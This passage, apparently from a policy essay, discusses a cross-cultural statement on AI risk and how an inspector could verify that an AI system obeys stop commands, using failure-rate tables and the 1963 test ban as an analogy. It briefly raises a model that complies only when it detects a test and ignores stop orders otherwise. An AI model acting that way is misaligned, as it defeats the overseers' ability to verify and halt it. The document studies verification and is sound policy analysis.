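| Secular | People who want to live would die, and many future lives might never begin | A reference to God or heaven |
| Confucian | Those in authority must protect the people who depend on them, and families could lose their descendants | A justification based only on individual rights |
| Buddhist | The first precept forbids killing, and a human birth is a rare chance to work towards liberation | A claim that only human lives matter |
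| Hindu | A ruler has a duty to protect his subjects, and the *Bhagavad Gita* tells people to act for the good of the world | A claim that nothing could ever follow this world |

The wording follows Chang's example in several ways. "Other living beings" is included for Buddhists, and secular readers have no reason to object to it. "Damage that people could never repair" leaves open whether another world will follow this one. A Hindu who is certain that some people will survive until Kalki comes can accept the second sentence, because it does not predict extinction. The statement also leaves out consciousness, so readers can sign it whether they believe machines have spirits or find the idea absurd.

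The main benefit is that each reader can defend the statement at home in familiar terms. A government that accepts the statement also admits that the danger is real, which gives its engineers and officials a reason to ask for money and authority to deal with it. The agreement would also survive if one of the justifications lost support.

But the second sentence covers everything from a disaster in one region to the death of everyone, so a minister can't use it to decide whether AI deserves more attention than pandemics. The phrase "the people who build and run" also leaves open who is in charge, as "human control" does. Leaving out consciousness may not work forever either. If many people came to believe that AI systems could suffer, a Buddhist might ask whether stopping one was a kind of killing, and the four readers would have no agreed theory for answering.

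### Enforcing a threshold

An inspector can't enforce the requirement "must be able to stop it" without knowing how reliably the system must stop. Suppose governments set a maximum share of stop commands that a system may ignore, and want 95 per cent confidence that it meets the limit. If the tests are independent and the system passes every one, the number of tests required is about 3 divided by that maximum share.

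| Permitted failure rate | Tests needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 |

The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests and in use. A model that complies only when it detects a test could pass three million tests.

Choosing a row brings back the disagreement that the drafters avoided. For example, two officials might agree with every sentence of the statement, and also agree that a stricter limit would lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.01 percentage points. The limit would also delay new medicines, which would lead to 2 million deaths. The first official counts only the 8 billion people now alive, expects the lower risk to save 800,000 lives, and rejects the limit. The second also counts a trillion future people, expects the lower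 risk to save about 101 million lives, and accepts it.

Negotiators would probably settle on a numerical limit by bargaining, without discussing future generations. That would be an incompletely theorized agreement on a practice, and it could work quite well until someone wanted to change the limit. Negotiators could make changes easier by putting the limit in a technical annex and setting a date to review it.

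The 1963 test ban shows how a loosely worded limit can lead to disputes. Besides banning tests in the atmosphere, the treaty prohibits underground explosions that spread radioactivity beyond a country's borders. The English text refers to radioactive "debris" abroad, while the equally authentic Russian text refers to radioactive fallout, arguably a higher threshold for a violation. Both superpowers later carried out underground tests that leaked, and each complained about the other's. They had no court or inspectorate to decide what counted as a violation. The ban on atmospheric tests caused far less trouble, because such explosions are hard to hide and any one of them is a violation.

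Drafters of an AI agreement could look for limits of that kind. "The system kept running for more than sixty seconds after an authorised operator ordered it to stop" is easier to check than "the system escaped meaningful human control". They would still have to decide who may examine the logs and whose interpretation prevails when two governments disagree. Those are the shared rules of evidence that Rawls thought an agreement needed, and governments can negotiate them without discussing their religious or philosophical traditions.
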